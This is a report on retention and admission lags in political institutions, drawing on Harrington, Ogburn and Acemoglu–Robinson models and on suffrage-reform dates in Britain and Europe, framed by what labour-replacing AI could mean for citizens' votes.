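# How long political institutions outlast the economic power behind them

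## What the lag is and how to measure it

Political institutions often change later than the economies around them. A group may become rich or indispensable to production and still have no vote, while another loses its wealth but keeps the seats its wealth once secured. Writers on politics have noticed this delay since at least the seventeenth century, but they disagree about how long it lasts and what ends it. Artificial intelligence makes the length of the delay a practical question. If machines did most of the work that people now do, citizens of democracies would still have votes, but rulers would no longer need much from those citizens. It would then matter a great deal whether their votes continued to count for five years or for a hundred.

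Nineteenth-century European political institutions were slow both to admit rising groups and to remove declining ones from power. British factory workers were a large class well before 1867, when Parliament first gave the vote to many of those in towns. Prussia's landowners benefited from a voting system that weighted votes by taxes paid and lasted until 1918, after industry had overtaken farming.

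Distinguishing de jure from de facto power helps in comparing such cases. De jure power is the power that law and the constitution assign, such as a vote, a seat or a veto. De facto power comes from wealth, organization, force or the ability to withhold cooperation, whatever the law says. *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson 2005) bases its account of politics on this distinction. It argues that political institutions allocate de jure power, that groups with greater economic power typically have more de facto power, and that a group that is strong today tries to change the institutions so that it will have more de jure power later. Such a change is useful to the group because its members can still vote at the next election after a strike or protest has ended.

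The material basis of an institution is the economic or military resources that gave others reason to concede to a group when the institution began. Factory workers had their labour and their numbers, and medieval barons had land and the soldiers it supported.

An admission lag is the time between a group's economic rise and its gaining formal political power. A retention lag is how long a group keeps effective power through an institution after its material basis has eroded. Often the institution then continues to exist in law without deciding anything important, which this report calls form without power. If a group's wealth declines in one decade, it starts losing important votes in another, and the law is changed to reflect the loss in a third, the retention lag ends at the first serious defeats, and the time after them counts as form without power.

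An institution's survival is therefore weak evidence of its power. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, called institutions "almost by definition persistent", and a chamber that has lost every political fight for fifty years may still meet regularly. It also matters whose power has survived. Harrington's *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), which describes England under an invented name, quotes an anonymous writer on boroughs that still sent members to Parliament although they were "so long since decayed and gone to naught". A member for such a borough had the same vote in the House of Commons as any other borough member, which helped any landowner who controlled the few remaining electors far more than it helped the former townspeople.

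Citizens who had lost their economic relevance would be a declining group that still had the vote, like the landowners rather than the factory workers. Retention lags are therefore the most directly relevant to them. Much of the famous evidence, though, is about how long new groups waited for admission, first the middle classes, then working men, then women. Some of this evidence is still useful, because when the group excluding the newcomers was itself losing economic power, the newcomers' wait also shows how long a declining group held on. But if that group was growing richer, as with factory owners who refused the vote to their own workers, the wait shows only that a strong group can exclude a weaker one.

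### From Harrington to Ogburn

Harrington argued that government follows property, above all property in land, so power must be as equal or unequal as people's estates. He called the distribution of land the "balance". He reckoned that medieval England consisted of some 60,000 knights' fees, parcels of land that each owed the king a soldier, and that about 250 lords, including bishops and abbots, held all of them. Those fees supplied the kingdom's whole army. The lords' place in Parliament was therefore backed by land and soldiers, while the common people who assembled there had "no more than a mere name".

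Then the balance moved. Henry VII, who appears in the book as Panurgus, feared his nobles and passed laws to weaken them. One law preserved farmhouses with twenty acres or more, which produced farmers who did not depend on a lord. Another broke up the nobles' bands of armed followers, and a third made it easier to sell estates. Henry VIII dissolved the monasteries, which brought still more land within reach of commoners. By Elizabeth's reign, in Harrington's telling, the balance was plainly on the popular side, yet king and lords went on governing until the civil war of the 1640s. He insisted that the dissolution of the government caused the war, rather than the reverse. Once the balance lies with the people, he wrote, the commonwealth is "already in the nature of them", though they do not see it, and lacks only time or political skill. He also remarked that when the house was full of peers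 whom kings had created with pensions instead of great estates, "there was nothing more empty", because it kept its form without the power.

The lag in this story is 157 years if it is counted from Henry VII's accession in 1485 to the outbreak of war in 1642, and about a century if it is counted from the end of the monasteries, around 1540. Neither figure fits well with Harrington's general rule that a government at odds with the balance is "of short continuance". He allowed for a longer struggle where nobles and people each held about half the land, and he might have said that England was in that state for most of the period. The lag proper would then start much later and be much shorter, but he didn't say when it started.

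Two centuries later Marx, in *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), widened the basis from land to the whole system of production. Its preface describes the economic structure of society as a foundation on which a legal and political superstructure rises. When the foundation changes, the superstructure changes "sooner or later". Because the theory sets no time limit, no delay counts as evidence against it, not even a parliament of landlords a hundred years into the industrial age. But Marx also thought that one could determine the economic change "with the precision of natural science", unlike the legal and political forms in which people become aware of the conflict and fight it out. If he was right, the start of a lag should be easy to date and the end hard.

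The American sociologist William F. Ogburn found the reverse. In 1922 he named the delay "cultural lag" and, unlike his predecessors, tried to measure one, using compensation for industrial accidents as his test case. Under the old common law, an injured worker in the United States had to sue and prove that the employer was at fault, and the employer could escape liability by showing that a fellow worker had caused the accident. This had been tolerable on farms and in small workshops but suited railways and steel mills poorly, and the states eventually replaced it with laws that paid injured workers more or less automatically. The end of the lag was easy to find. No state had a general compensation law in force before 1910, 22 had one by 1915 and 40 by 1920, and Ogburn settled on 1915 as the end date.

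He had no accident statistics for the start of the lag, so he estimated them from later figures. About 3.5 million men held industrial jobs in 1870. If they died at work at the rate he calculated for 1913, one per thousand a year, there were 3,500 deaths in 1870. By the same reasoning, there were about 100,000 injuries that disabled a man for four weeks or more. He thought this was plenty to justify a law. He put the change in conditions somewhere between 1850 and 1870 and the lag at "about a half-century", though his own dates give a range of 45 to 65 years.

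The arithmetic is careful, but the step from 3,500 deaths to "a law was due" is a judgement, and someone with other views of employers' duties would have chosen a different date. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a later study of the lag concept's history, records that critics attacked it as subjective, and attributes its long popularity to the way it let social scientists take sides while appearing to measure. In politics, Ogburn suspected that electing legislators by locality had suited a country of isolated settlements better than an industrial one, but he conceded that this would be hard to prove and did not put a figure on the delay.

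Ogburn's lag also differs from a retention lag because it is a period in which society as a whole would have done better with a new rule, while a retention lag is a period in which a particular group still gets its way and may be quite happy with the existing rule. He came close to this distinction when he listed the causes of delay. He noted that workers felt the need for compensation, but the whole society had to pass the law, and the richer classes saw a cost and no benefit.

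### Choosing the dates

A lag is the time between two dates, so its length depends on which two are chosen. Suppose landowners control a country's upper house, which can veto any law. The first factories open in 1820. For a while the landowners grow richer by selling food to the new towns, and their share of the nation's wealth peaks in 1840. Industrial output overtakes farm output in 1860. In 1880 the upper house tries to block a tax on land and fails. This is its first defeat on something its members cared about, and more follow. In 1910 a reform act abolishes the veto.

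| The lag starts with | Years to the first lost decision (1880) | Years to the legal reform (1910) |
|---|---|---|
| The first factories (1820) | 60 | 90 |
| The peak of landed wealth (1840) | 40 | 70 |
| Industry overtaking farming (1860) | 20 | 50 |

Three historians can all have their facts right and still disagree about how long the landowners held on, with one reporting 90 years, another 50, and a third no more than 20.

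These numbers are not equally good. The first factories are a poor starting point for a retention lag, since in this country they made the landowners richer. They are a more natural starting point for the admission lag of the factory workers, though still an early one. Counting from the peak of landed wealth includes years when the landowners' power needed no special explanation. The year in which industry overtakes farming is better, but a class that has just slipped below half of the economy is not ruined and can still pay for newspapers, candidates and lawyers. A lag in years therefore means little without some idea of how far the group had fallen by the end of it. Holding power for fifty years with 40 per cent of the nation's wealth would be unremarkable, but doing so with 2 per cent would be astonishing. The second case is closer to that of citizens whose labour nobody needed.

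The end date is no easier to choose. A single lost decision may be an accident, or a retreat the group made to keep something it valued more, so a run of defeats on the matters it fought hardest over is a safer marker. The date of a legal reform is easy to look up, which is probably why it is used so often, but it can be too late or too early. In the invented country, the reform comes thirty years after the upper house began to lose. Elsewhere, the group may keep its power by other means after the reform. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) models an elite that responds to losing de jure power by investing more in de facto power, in some conditions enough to cancel the reform's effect entirely.

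For the invented landowners the most defensible figure is 20 years of retained power, followed by 30 of form without much power behind it.

### Cases that drop out of the count

Even if every lag is dated correctly, the average can come out too long, because scholars interested in persistence write about institutions that persisted. An institution that collapsed three years after its supporters lost their money tends to appear, if at all, in a history of revolutions.

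Institutions that still hold power today bias the average in the opposite direction, since they have no end date. Leaving them out removes the longest lags from the average, and treating them as if they had ended this year still makes it too low.

Suppose the invented country has four neighbours whose landowners also lost their material basis in 1860, and someone measures the lags in 1960. The upper house took 5 years to lose its power in two of the neighbours and 60 years in the third. In the fourth, it is still blocking bills after 100 years. A student of persistence who ignores the two quick collapses and averages only finished cases gets 40 years, from the invented country's 20 and the third neighbour's 60. The average of all four finished cases is 22.5 years. Including the unfinished case at 100 years raises the average to 38, which is a minimum because that house may keep its power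 for decades more. The median of the five cases is 20 years however long that house lasts.

The list of cases should include every group that lost its material basis, regardless of what happened to its institutions afterwards. If an institution still holds power, its lag should be recorded as "at least" the number of years since that loss. The same applies to some institutions that have ended. Prussia's franchise, for example, fell amid military defeat and revolution in 1918, and nobody knows how long it would have lasted in peacetime.

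## What formal models say about institutions that outlast the power behind them

Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of why an institution keeps working after the circumstances that produced it have gone. They typically reduce a country to two or three groups with simple aims, then work out what those groups would do. The results show which quantities the length of a retention lag would depend on, but they don't provide dates.

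### The vote as a promise

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) used the best-known of these models to explain why the rich elites of nineteenth-century Europe agreed to democracy even though it could let a poor majority tax them. They argued that the elites feared revolution and that the vote was the only concession the poor could rely on.

In the model, an elite governs and the poor, who are the majority, have no vote. In most years the poor cannot organize a revolt, but occasionally a slump or a lost war gives them the chance. The elite can then offer them money, but the poor know that the threat of revolt will probably have passed by next year, and that the elite will then have no reason to keep paying. The elite can instead let the poor vote. The poor can then set taxes every year, whether or not they could still revolt.

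In an invented example, one rich person has an income of 300 and ten citizens have 80 each, so the average is 100. The government shares tax revenue equally among all eleven. It can tax at most 20 per cent, because at higher rates people would move their work to where it can't be taxed. With the full tax, each citizen ends up with 84. A revolution would destroy a quarter of the economy and leave the ten citizens to divide the rest, which gives them 82.5 each from then on. They therefore prefer democracy, which brings the full tax, to revolution, and prefer revolution to staying at 80.

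Suppose also that they value a payment next year at 0.9 of the same payment now. If revolt is possible in one year out of ten, and the elite keeps power but pays the full tax only in those years, its offer is worth a steady 80.8. The citizens would rather revolt, so the elite gives them the vote. If revolt is possible in seven years out of ten, the same offer is worth 82.9, and the citizens accept it.

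A working class that is always dangerous is less likely to get the vote than one that is only occasionally dangerous. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state without full democracy while Britain and France extended the vote.

In this theory, citizens bargain for a retention lag. If they expected the vote to become worthless as soon as they dispersed, it would be no better than a cash payment. The 2000 article assumes that nobody can take the vote back once it has been granted, so it cannot explain how long the lag lasts. It justifies this assumption on the grounds that excluding people becomes hard once political parties have formed. The citizens in the model also never lose their power permanently. They could always become a threat again, unlike people whose labour and cooperation nobody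 would ever need again.

Some historians doubt that fear of revolution was the main motive for extending the vote. Gertrude Himmelfarb argued that British politicians did it because they expected the new voters to support them. In 1866 Benjamin Disraeli helped to defeat a Liberal reform bill, and a year later, as a leading minister in Lord Derby's minority Conservative government, he carried a more radical one. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the Conservatives lost the next election, and that the reform enlarged the electorate by 145 per cent in the boroughs but only 45 per cent in the counties, where Conservative support was concentrated. They accept that a lost election does not prove what Disraeli intended. They think both parties believed popular pressure had made reform inevitable, and each tried to secure the terms that would hurt it least. They also concede that the threat of revolution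 does not explain why British women got the vote, which they attribute mostly to changing social values.

Even if this reply is right, party rivalry still explains a good deal. A government that passes a reform because its opponents would otherwise pass a worse one is acting for partisan reasons, even if riots put reform on the agenda. The timing of reforms in many countries is better evidence on this than Disraeli's motives. The motive for a reform also affects how long the vote keeps its value. A party that has recruited new voters has a reason to defend their right to vote even when they no longer frighten anyone, because they still win it seats, and the opposing party has a reason to take that right away.

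### When a coup pays

Acemoglu and Robinson, in *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), dropped the assumption that democracy is permanent. In this version the elite sometimes gets a chance to overthrow it, and may want to because democracy redistributes income. Acemoglu and Robinson's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) gives the condition for a coup in its simplest form. A coup pays when

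(1 − φ)y_r > y_r + τ(ȳ − y_r) − C(τ)ȳ

The left side is what a member of the elite has after a coup, where y_r is that person's income and φ is the fraction of income that the coup destroys. The right side is what the same person has under democracy, where ȳ is average income and τ is the tax rate that voters choose. Everyone pays the same rate and gets an equal share back, so people with above-average incomes lose money. C(τ) is the waste that taxation causes, as a fraction of average income.

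For the same eleven people, if C(τ) is τ²/2, the tax rate that suits the ten citizens best is exactly 20 per cent. The rich person pays 60 and gets back 20, less 2 for waste, which leaves 258 out of 300. The loss is 42, or 14 per cent, so the rich person gains from a coup if it destroys less than 14 per cent of income.

The citizens can try to prevent a coup by promising lower taxes, but they have the same difficulty as the elite had earlier, because they may raise taxes again once the danger is over. Suppose there is an even chance that they will keep their word. A promise of no tax is then worth 279 to the rich person, halfway between 300 and 258, and it cannot prevent a coup that costs less than 7 per cent. If a coup costs between 7 and 14 per cent, some promise of lower taxes will prevent it. At a cost of 10 per cent, for example, the citizens must promise a tax rate of about 9 per cent.

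Acemoglu and Robinson call a democracy in this middle range "semiconsolidated". Everyone still votes and the elected government stays in office, but the voters have promised to levy less than half the tax they want. They cite the political scientist Leonard Wantchekon, who argued that in El Salvador in the 1990s the majority's parties offered less redistribution at elections because they feared provoking a coup. Measuring democracy's survival by counting elections would miss this concession. Concessions can also fail to prevent a coup. In Chile, Salvador Allende's government gave its soldiers larger pay rises than civilians of the same grade, but they overthrew it in 1973.

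The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued that democracy lasts only if every important group has some chance of winning elections. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite never wins elections but may still tolerate them, because an elite strong enough to overthrow a government is also strong enough to get much of what it wants from that government.

Greater inequality raises the threshold considerably. If the rich person has 500 and the ten citizens have 60 each, the average is still 100, but the citizens now prefer a tax of 40 per cent, and the rich person gains from any coup that destroys less than about 34 per cent of income. A coup that destroyed a quarter of all income would therefore benefit the rich person in this society, though not in the first. This assumes that poorer voters demand and get higher taxes.

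The calculation so far covers a single year. The book also has a version in which the elite pays for the coup once and then avoids the tax until the citizens are next able to revolt and restore democracy. This version divides the 14 per cent threshold by 1 − β(1 − q), where β is the value of next year's income relative to this year's, and q is the chance in any year that the citizens can revolt. With β at 0.9, the elite gains from a coup that costs less than 30 per cent of a year's income if revolt is possible in four years out of ten, and less than 74 per cent if it is possible in one year out of ten. If revolt is never possible, the threshold is 140 per cent, so the elite would gain even from a coup that destroyed everything produced that year.

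The citizens' ability to revolt therefore protects their democracy even in years when they don't use it, because it shortens the time during which a coup's backers would benefit. If citizens permanently lost that ability, coups would become far more rewarding, and perhaps also cheaper if machines kept producing during strikes.

On this account, democracy should last longest where coups are costly, taxes on the rich are modest and citizens can still threaten unrest. People also have a reason to fight for democracy if they have invested in parties and trade unions that would be worthless under a dictatorship. Democracy should collapse suddenly when the cost of a coup falls below a threshold, most likely in a crisis. In the example, a democracy that had survived by cutting taxes collapses if the cost falls from 8 to 6 per cent. But nobody can observe the cost of a coup that hasn't happened,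 and crises occur at random, so the model can't be used to predict when a democracy will collapse.

### Buying back lost power

Acemoglu and Robinson's 2008 model deals with economic arrangements that survive changes in political institutions. Latin American countries changed their constitutions often (Colombia had eight in the nineteenth century) and abolished forced labour, but in many of them relations between landowners and farm workers changed little. The elite in the model loses de jure power but keeps its wealth, whereas citizens whose work lost its value would lose economic power but keep de jure power. The model is still relevant to their case because it shows how easily one kind of power can make up for the loss of the other.

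The model has a few landowners and many workers. Every year each landowner decides how much to spend on lobbying, bribes or hired gunmen. The workers' strength depends partly on luck, because they organize better in some years than in others, and democracy increases it by a fixed amount. Whichever side is stronger decides how the labour market works this year and whether the country will be a democracy next year. If the landowners win, they push wages down to what a worker could earn alone on a small plot.

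Suppose there are ten landowners, democracy adds 20 units to the citizens' strength, and a unit of money buys the landowners a unit of strength. Each landowner spends until one more unit of money would add only one unit to their expected income. They gain the same from winning in a democracy as in a dictatorship, so they raise their chances to the same level in both. In a democracy this takes 20 more units, or 2 from each landowner. The landowners are a little poorer, but the workers are no more likely to get a free labour market than under the dictatorship. The model's name for this result is invariance.

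Workers do not respond in the same way because there are too many of them. Suppose that winning is worth 1,000 to the landowners as a group, and that spending one more unit raises their chance of winning by half a percentage point. The group then gains 5 for each unit spent. If there are four landowners, the one who spends it gets back 1.25 and makes a profit. If there are ten, the one who spends it gets back 0.5, a loss, and would rather leave the spending to the others. Among a million workers, each worker's share is almost nothing, so the model assumes that workers cannot buy more strength.

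Exact invariance depends on convenient assumptions. If democracy makes the landowners' money less effective, for instance by restraining their gunmen, or if new labour laws take time to undo, the landowners recover only part of what they lost. The country then alternates between democracy and dictatorship, and is more likely to be a democracy next year if it is one now.

A captured democracy appears when the political system is harder to change than economic policy. The landowners may then be too weak to abolish elections but strong enough to decide how employers treat workers, so democracy can survive for a long time while they get the labour laws they want. In this version of the model, repression of workers can even be more likely in a democracy than in a dictatorship. Acemoglu and Robinson include the US South after slavery among their examples.

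An elite of this kind should hold on to power longest when it is small, patient and profits greatly from that power. It should weaken when other industries offer workers better wages, because the landowners then have less to gain from controlling the labour market. If stronger democratic rights moderately increase the citizens' legal advantage, the landowners try so much harder that they win more often than before. A very large increase can make them give up, after which democracy is permanent. However, with the same laws and wealth, either outcome may be possible, depending on what the landowners expect of each other.

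The model yields probabilities, which one could try to turn into a duration. If a democracy has a 5 per cent chance of ending in each period, it will last 20 periods on average. But a period might be a year or the life of a parliament, and the 5 per cent would have to come from outside the model.

The same arithmetic applies to citizens whose strength declines while they keep their votes. If the citizens in the example lost 20 units of strength every year, each landowner could spend 2 units less and win as often as before. The landowners would become more likely to win only if the citizens' strength kept falling after the landowners had cut their spending to nothing. This exact result again depends on the convenient assumptions. But a few hundred declining landowners can organize to protect their position more easily than many millions of citizens can, and this point depends much less on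 those assumptions. The history of landed elites may therefore give too hopeful a picture of how long citizens would keep their position.

### Rules that tell people when to resist

In the models so far, citizens can act together whenever the opportunity arises. Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) treats acting together as the main difficulty. His model has a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler can survive opposition from one group but not from both, and so has a reason to rob one and share the proceeds with the other.

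Suppose the ruler takes 4 from the first group and gives 1 to the second. Each group loses 1 if it resists, and resistance succeeds only if both take part. The first group would give up 1 to save 4 if it could count on help. The second group would lose 1 by resisting, plus the 1 it had received, so it would not resist if this happened only once. If the situation will recur, the second group may help, because it could be robbed next time and need the first group's help. But the two groups must agree on what counts as an abuse, and Weingast argued that a constitution can settle this in advance. If everyone knows that cancelling an election is the signal to resist, the ruler has good reason to hold it.

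James Fearon's *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2011) argues that elections help citizens coordinate protest against a government. Fearon objects that elections are unnecessary in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, because a dictator with a typical citizen's income would choose the same taxes as an elected government would. In his own explanation, citizens judge a government from their separate experiences and don't know how many others are dissatisfied, so anyone who protests may end up protesting alone. An election with a known date and known rules gives everyone the same information at the same time, and so does cancelling it. Subtle fraud is more dangerous than obvious fraud because some people will notice it and others won't.

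This gives an institution a way to outlast the wealth of the people it protects. A ruler who believes that cancelling an election would bring the whole country out in protest will not cancel it, and that belief can persist for generations without anyone testing it. But if crowds could no longer stop production, and soldiers or police no longer had to choose whether to obey, people could coordinate perfectly and still achieve nothing. The ruler might take a long time to discover this, and the vote would keep its power until then.

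Collapse can be very fast for the same reason. When nobody resists one abuse, everyone learns that resistance is unlikely, so the next abuse is safer for the ruler. This can happen without any change in the country's economy. The models also do not give a number of years, because the same wealth, weapons and population can support either a stable outcome in which people resist and the constitution lasts or one in which nobody resists and it does not.

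### Institutions that change their own support

*A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, by Avner Greif and David Laitin (2004), examines how an institution can slowly change the conditions that support it, even when those conditions look fixed in any one year. An institution is self-reinforcing if it gradually widens the range of circumstances in which people would still choose to follow it, and self-undermining if it narrows that range, even though everyone may keep obeying the rules for now.

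Two examples are medieval Venice and Genoa, where powerful clans threatened the peace. Venice developed rules that kept any one clan from controlling the doge, its elected head, and that spread the rewards of office widely, so over time people had less reason to depend on a clan. From the 1190s, Genoa hired an outsider, called a podestà, to govern for a year at a time with his own soldiers. He kept the clans in balance, and the city prospered for long periods. But each clan kept its fortified houses and armed followers in case the balance failed, and the arrangement grew more fragile as these preparations continued.

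Democracy could make itself more or less secure. The parties and unions that develop under it help to protect it, and so do schools, which expanded in Britain and France around the time these countries extended the vote. But an elected government might also encourage changes that leave it less dependent on its citizens, perhaps because citizens vote for the prosperity those changes bring.

Greif and Laitin's idea also shows what it would take to turn the coup condition into a number of years. Suppose, for illustration, that a coup in the society of eleven people would at first destroy 30 per cent of income, and that this cost falls by half a percentage point a year. For 32 years nothing happens. Then the cost reaches 14 per cent and the citizens have to start offering lower taxes to prevent a coup. After another 14 years it reaches 7 per cent, and no promise they can make is enough. If the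 cost falls by two points a year instead, the same two stages last 8 years and three and a half. The difference comes entirely from the speed of the decline, which somebody would have to measure. Citizens who saw the decline coming would have the best chance of stopping it in the first stage, while a coup was still costly, but during that stage their taxes and elections would give them no sign that anything was wrong.

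## Dates of suffrage reform compared with dates of industrialization

Britain industrialized before any other country, but several less industrial countries gave all men the vote before Britain did. France did so in 1848, when more than half of its workers were still in farming, and Britain in 1918, when fewer than one in ten were. If economic change drove suffrage reform, it did so at very different stages of industrialization in different countries. Scholars have tried to explain these differences by fear of revolution, war, rivalry between parties and demand for public services.

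### Britain from 1832 to 1928

Before 1832, seats in the House of Commons had little to do with where people lived or worked. Old Sarum in Wiltshire had once been a cathedral town, but in the 1220s the bishop moved his cathedral to nearby Salisbury and the townspeople followed. Six hundred years later the hill was empty but still had two members of Parliament. Its eleven voters in 1831 were all landowners who lived elsewhere. Manchester, the centre of the world's cotton industry, had about 142,000 people and no member of its own. A Manchester man who owned freehold land worth forty shillings a year could vote for the two members for the county of Lancashire, but he had to travel some fifty miles to Lancaster to do so.

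Whoever owned Old Sarum controlled its two seats in Parliament. The Earl of Caledon paid £60,000 for it in 1802, although it brought in no more than about £700 a year. At thirty times the annual rent, the land would have cost £21,000, so he seems to have paid about £39,000 for the seats.

The Reform Act of 1832 gave Manchester two members of Parliament, about fifty years after the town's first large cotton mills opened in the 1780s and 31 years after the census of 1801 found some 70,000 people there. The Act also abolished 56 small boroughs, including Old Sarum. In every borough it gave the vote to men who occupied property worth £10 a year, which let in manufacturers and shopkeepers but kept out nearly all factory workers. In Preston, where almost every man had been able to vote, the new rule shut out younger working men.

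The 1867 act gave the vote to many working-class householders in towns, and the 1884 act extended similar terms to the counties, where miners and farm labourers lived. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to men at 21 and to women over 30 who were householders or wives of householders. In 1928 women got the vote on the same terms as men.

| Reform | Who could vote afterwards | Workers in farming | People living in towns |
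|---|---|---|---|
| 1832 | About 1 in 5 men | 25% | 44% |
| 1867 | About 1 in 3 men | 15% | 65% |
| 1884 | About 2 in 3 men | 13% | 70% |
| 1918 | Nearly all men, and about 3 in 4 of all adults | 7% | 79% |
| 1928 | Nearly all adults | 6% | 80% |

The farming figures are estimates for Great Britain by the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole. The town figures, and the voting figures up to 1884, are for England and Wales. The economic figures come from the nearest census, and the voting figures are approximate. Before 1832 about one man in eight could vote.

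Parliament passed no general reform between 1801 and 1831, when farming's share of the workforce fell by about eleven percentage points, but it passed two between 1831 and 1871, when that share fell by about ten. Because the franchise changed in jumps while the economy changed gradually, the economic figures alone can't explain why a reform came in one year and not twenty years earlier.

A fixed property test can also let more people vote without any new law. The electorate of England and Wales grew from about 650,000 after the first Reform Act to about a million in 1866, mostly because the population grew but partly because rising rents pushed more homes above the £10 threshold. *Conquered or Granted?* (Przeworski 2009), a worldwide history of voting rights, mentions a more extreme case in Brazil, which set an income requirement in 1824 and doubled it in 1846. By one historian's account,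 inflation had still let in everyone except beggars and vagabonds. Both are cases of institutional drift, in which a rule's effect changes while its wording stays much the same.

The admission lag for British industrial workers depends heavily on the dates chosen. On Deane and Cole's figures, industry began to employ more people than farming in the 1810s, although newer estimates put this some decades earlier. The lag is roughly 50 years if measured from about 1815 to the Reform Act of 1867, but 135 years if measured from 1783, a conventional date for the start of rapid industrial growth, to 1918, when all men could vote. Neither is a retention lag, because the manufacturers who helped to keep workers from voting after 1832 were growing richer.

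### The same dates in other countries

*Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) lists the dates of suffrage reforms across Europe, so Britain can be compared with four of its neighbours. The economist W. W. Rostow dated the start of rapid industrial growth in many countries. Later historians doubt that growth began so suddenly, but Rostow at least applied the same idea to every country. He gave no date for the Netherlands, where industry grew quickly from the 1860s.

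| Country | Rapid industrial growth begins | Industry employs more people than farming | All or nearly all men can vote | Lag from the start of growth | Lag from industry overtaking farming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1783 | 1810s | 1918 | 135 years | About 100 years |
| Belgium | 1833 | 1880s | 1893 | 60 years | About 10 years |
| France | 1830 | About 1950 | 1848 | 18 years | Vote came about 100 years earlier |
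| Netherlands | 1860s | 1890s | 1917 | About 50 years | About 20 years |
| Sweden | 1868 | 1930s | 1907 | 39 years | Vote came about 25 years earlier |

In France and Sweden, whether suffrage reform lagged industrialization depends on the start date. Reform came late in all five countries if the lag is counted from the first burst of industrial growth. But French men could vote a century before industry overtook farming, and counting from that later point cuts Belgium's lag from 60 years to about 10. Britain's lag is long on either measure, which is a good reason not to treat Britain as typical.

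The date of suffrage reform is also hard to fix, because votes did not always count equally. In Belgium in 1893 every man got one vote, but owners of houses or land could have a second, and men with higher education could have as many as three in all. Dating the reform from 1919, when votes became equal, adds 26 years to the Belgian lag.

Sweden weighted votes by wealth more heavily. In 1866 it replaced a parliament of four estates (nobles, clergy, burghers and farmers) with two chambers. Voters for the lower chamber had to meet a property or income test. The upper chamber depended on local elections, in which taxpayers had votes in proportion to their taxed income and property. Rural districts at first had no limit on one person's votes, and in 1871 a single voter held more than half the votes in 54 of them. The reform of 1907 gave nearly all men over 24 a vote for the lower chamber, and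 a companion measure capped each voter at 40 votes in local elections. Sweden decided to abolish the weighting in December 1918, gave women the vote in 1919, and held its first election under the new rules in 1921. The lag from 1868 is 39 years for men's vote in the lower chamber and about 50 for an equal say in choosing both chambers.

Some votes were equal but had little effect. France kept universal male suffrage in law under the Second Empire, but Aidt and Jensen record that the government systematically manipulated elections from 1852 to 1869. If the French lag ends when elections became free, it lasts 40 years instead of 18. Denmark gave most men over 30 the vote in 1849. The Liberals later won a majority in the lower chamber, but a Conservative government ruled by provisional laws, without parliament's authority, from 1875 to 1901. If the Danish lag ends when voters could choose their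 government, instead of with the constitution of 1849, it is 52 years longer.

The same problem affects Acemoglu and Robinson's example of Germany as a country that offered welfare instead of full democracy. All German men over 25 could vote for the national parliament from 1871, so Przeworski objects that their theory needs a special argument that this vote was ineffective. That argument has some merit, because the German parliament could not choose the government, but the same reasoning would also require discounting Danish votes.

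Outside Europe, suffrage reform sometimes came before industrialization. Most American states had dropped their property tests for white men by the 1830s, when fewer than one American in ten lived in a town, and North Carolina removed the last of them in 1856. Rostow put the start of rapid industrial growth in the United States at 1843. White working men therefore had the vote before they became an industrial class, and the new western states had good reason to offer it because they wanted settlers. From 1870 the constitution barred states from denying the vote because of race, but southern officials blocked most black voters after 1877. Black southerners did not effectively gain the vote until 1965, according to the encyclopedia article *Universal suffrage*.

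New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when its economy depended largely on exporting wool and frozen meat. The bill passed the upper house by 20 votes to 18, after two opponents of women's suffrage changed sides to embarrass the premier, Richard Seddon.

It is hard to date the start of the lag for women, because they had always worked and no single economic change marks their rise. Przeworski gives figures for women in non-manual jobs, who might have been expected to lead the demand for the vote. They made up 1.5 per cent of adult women in Sweden in 1900, 2.4 per cent in Denmark in 1901, 1.6 per cent in Germany in 1907 and 2.8 per cent in France in 1901. France had the highest share but was the last of the four to let women vote, in the mid-1940s. Measured from men's suffrage instead, the lag was 2 years in the Netherlands, 97 in France and 123 in Switzerland.

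### What set the dates

In 1819 cavalry charged a crowd of some 60,000 people who had gathered in Manchester to demand parliamentary reform. Parliament did not pass the Reform Act until 1832. If fear of revolution brought it about, the government must have been more afraid in 1832 than in 1819, which is hard to show because fear is difficult to measure.

Aidt and Jensen measured the threat of revolution by counting revolutions in other countries, because news of a revolution would alarm governments and encourage their opponents. They counted an event as a revolution only if at least two armed blocs with substantial popular support each controlled important parts of the state for a month or more. Europe had 16 major revolutions between 1820 and 1918. English newspapers reported the Paris revolution of July 1830 within days. Lord Grey, who became prime minister that November, said he was "reforming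 to preserve, not to overthrow".

Their list of dates shows a pattern even without statistical modelling. Of the 35 reforms it records in twelve western European countries between 1820 and 1919, 21 came in the year of a major revolution somewhere in Europe or in the two years after it. Such years make up a fifth of the period, so reforms were about six times as frequent in them as in other years. A few of the matches are accidents, such as Denmark's reform of 1915, which came just before the Portuguese revolt of that year.

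Aidt and Jensen's main model covers the twelve countries from 1820 to 1938. It allows for income, town population, schooling and war, as well as lasting differences between countries. In simplified form it is

S(t) = 0.93 S(t−1) + 1.86 R(t) + other terms

where S(t) is the percentage of men who could vote in year t (or of all citizens, once women could vote too) and R(t) is the number of major revolutions abroad that year. One revolution adds 1.86 percentage points at once. Aidt and Jensen also report a long-run effect of around 30 points, which is easy to misread. The formula gives an effect of about that size only if there is an extra revolution every year from then on. The effect of a single revolution shrinks by 7 per cent a year, to about 0.9 points after a decade. This doesn't mean that people lose the vote again. Countries that did not react at the time may simply catch up.

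To study timing, they estimated the chance that a country would pass a major reform in a given year. They report that one more revolution abroad raises the odds by 75 per cent, but this seems to understate their result. The 0.75 is a coefficient from a logistic model, so a revolution multiplies the odds by e^0.75, or about 2.1. If a country had a 4 per cent chance of reform in an ordinary year, a revolution abroad would raise it to about 8 per cent.

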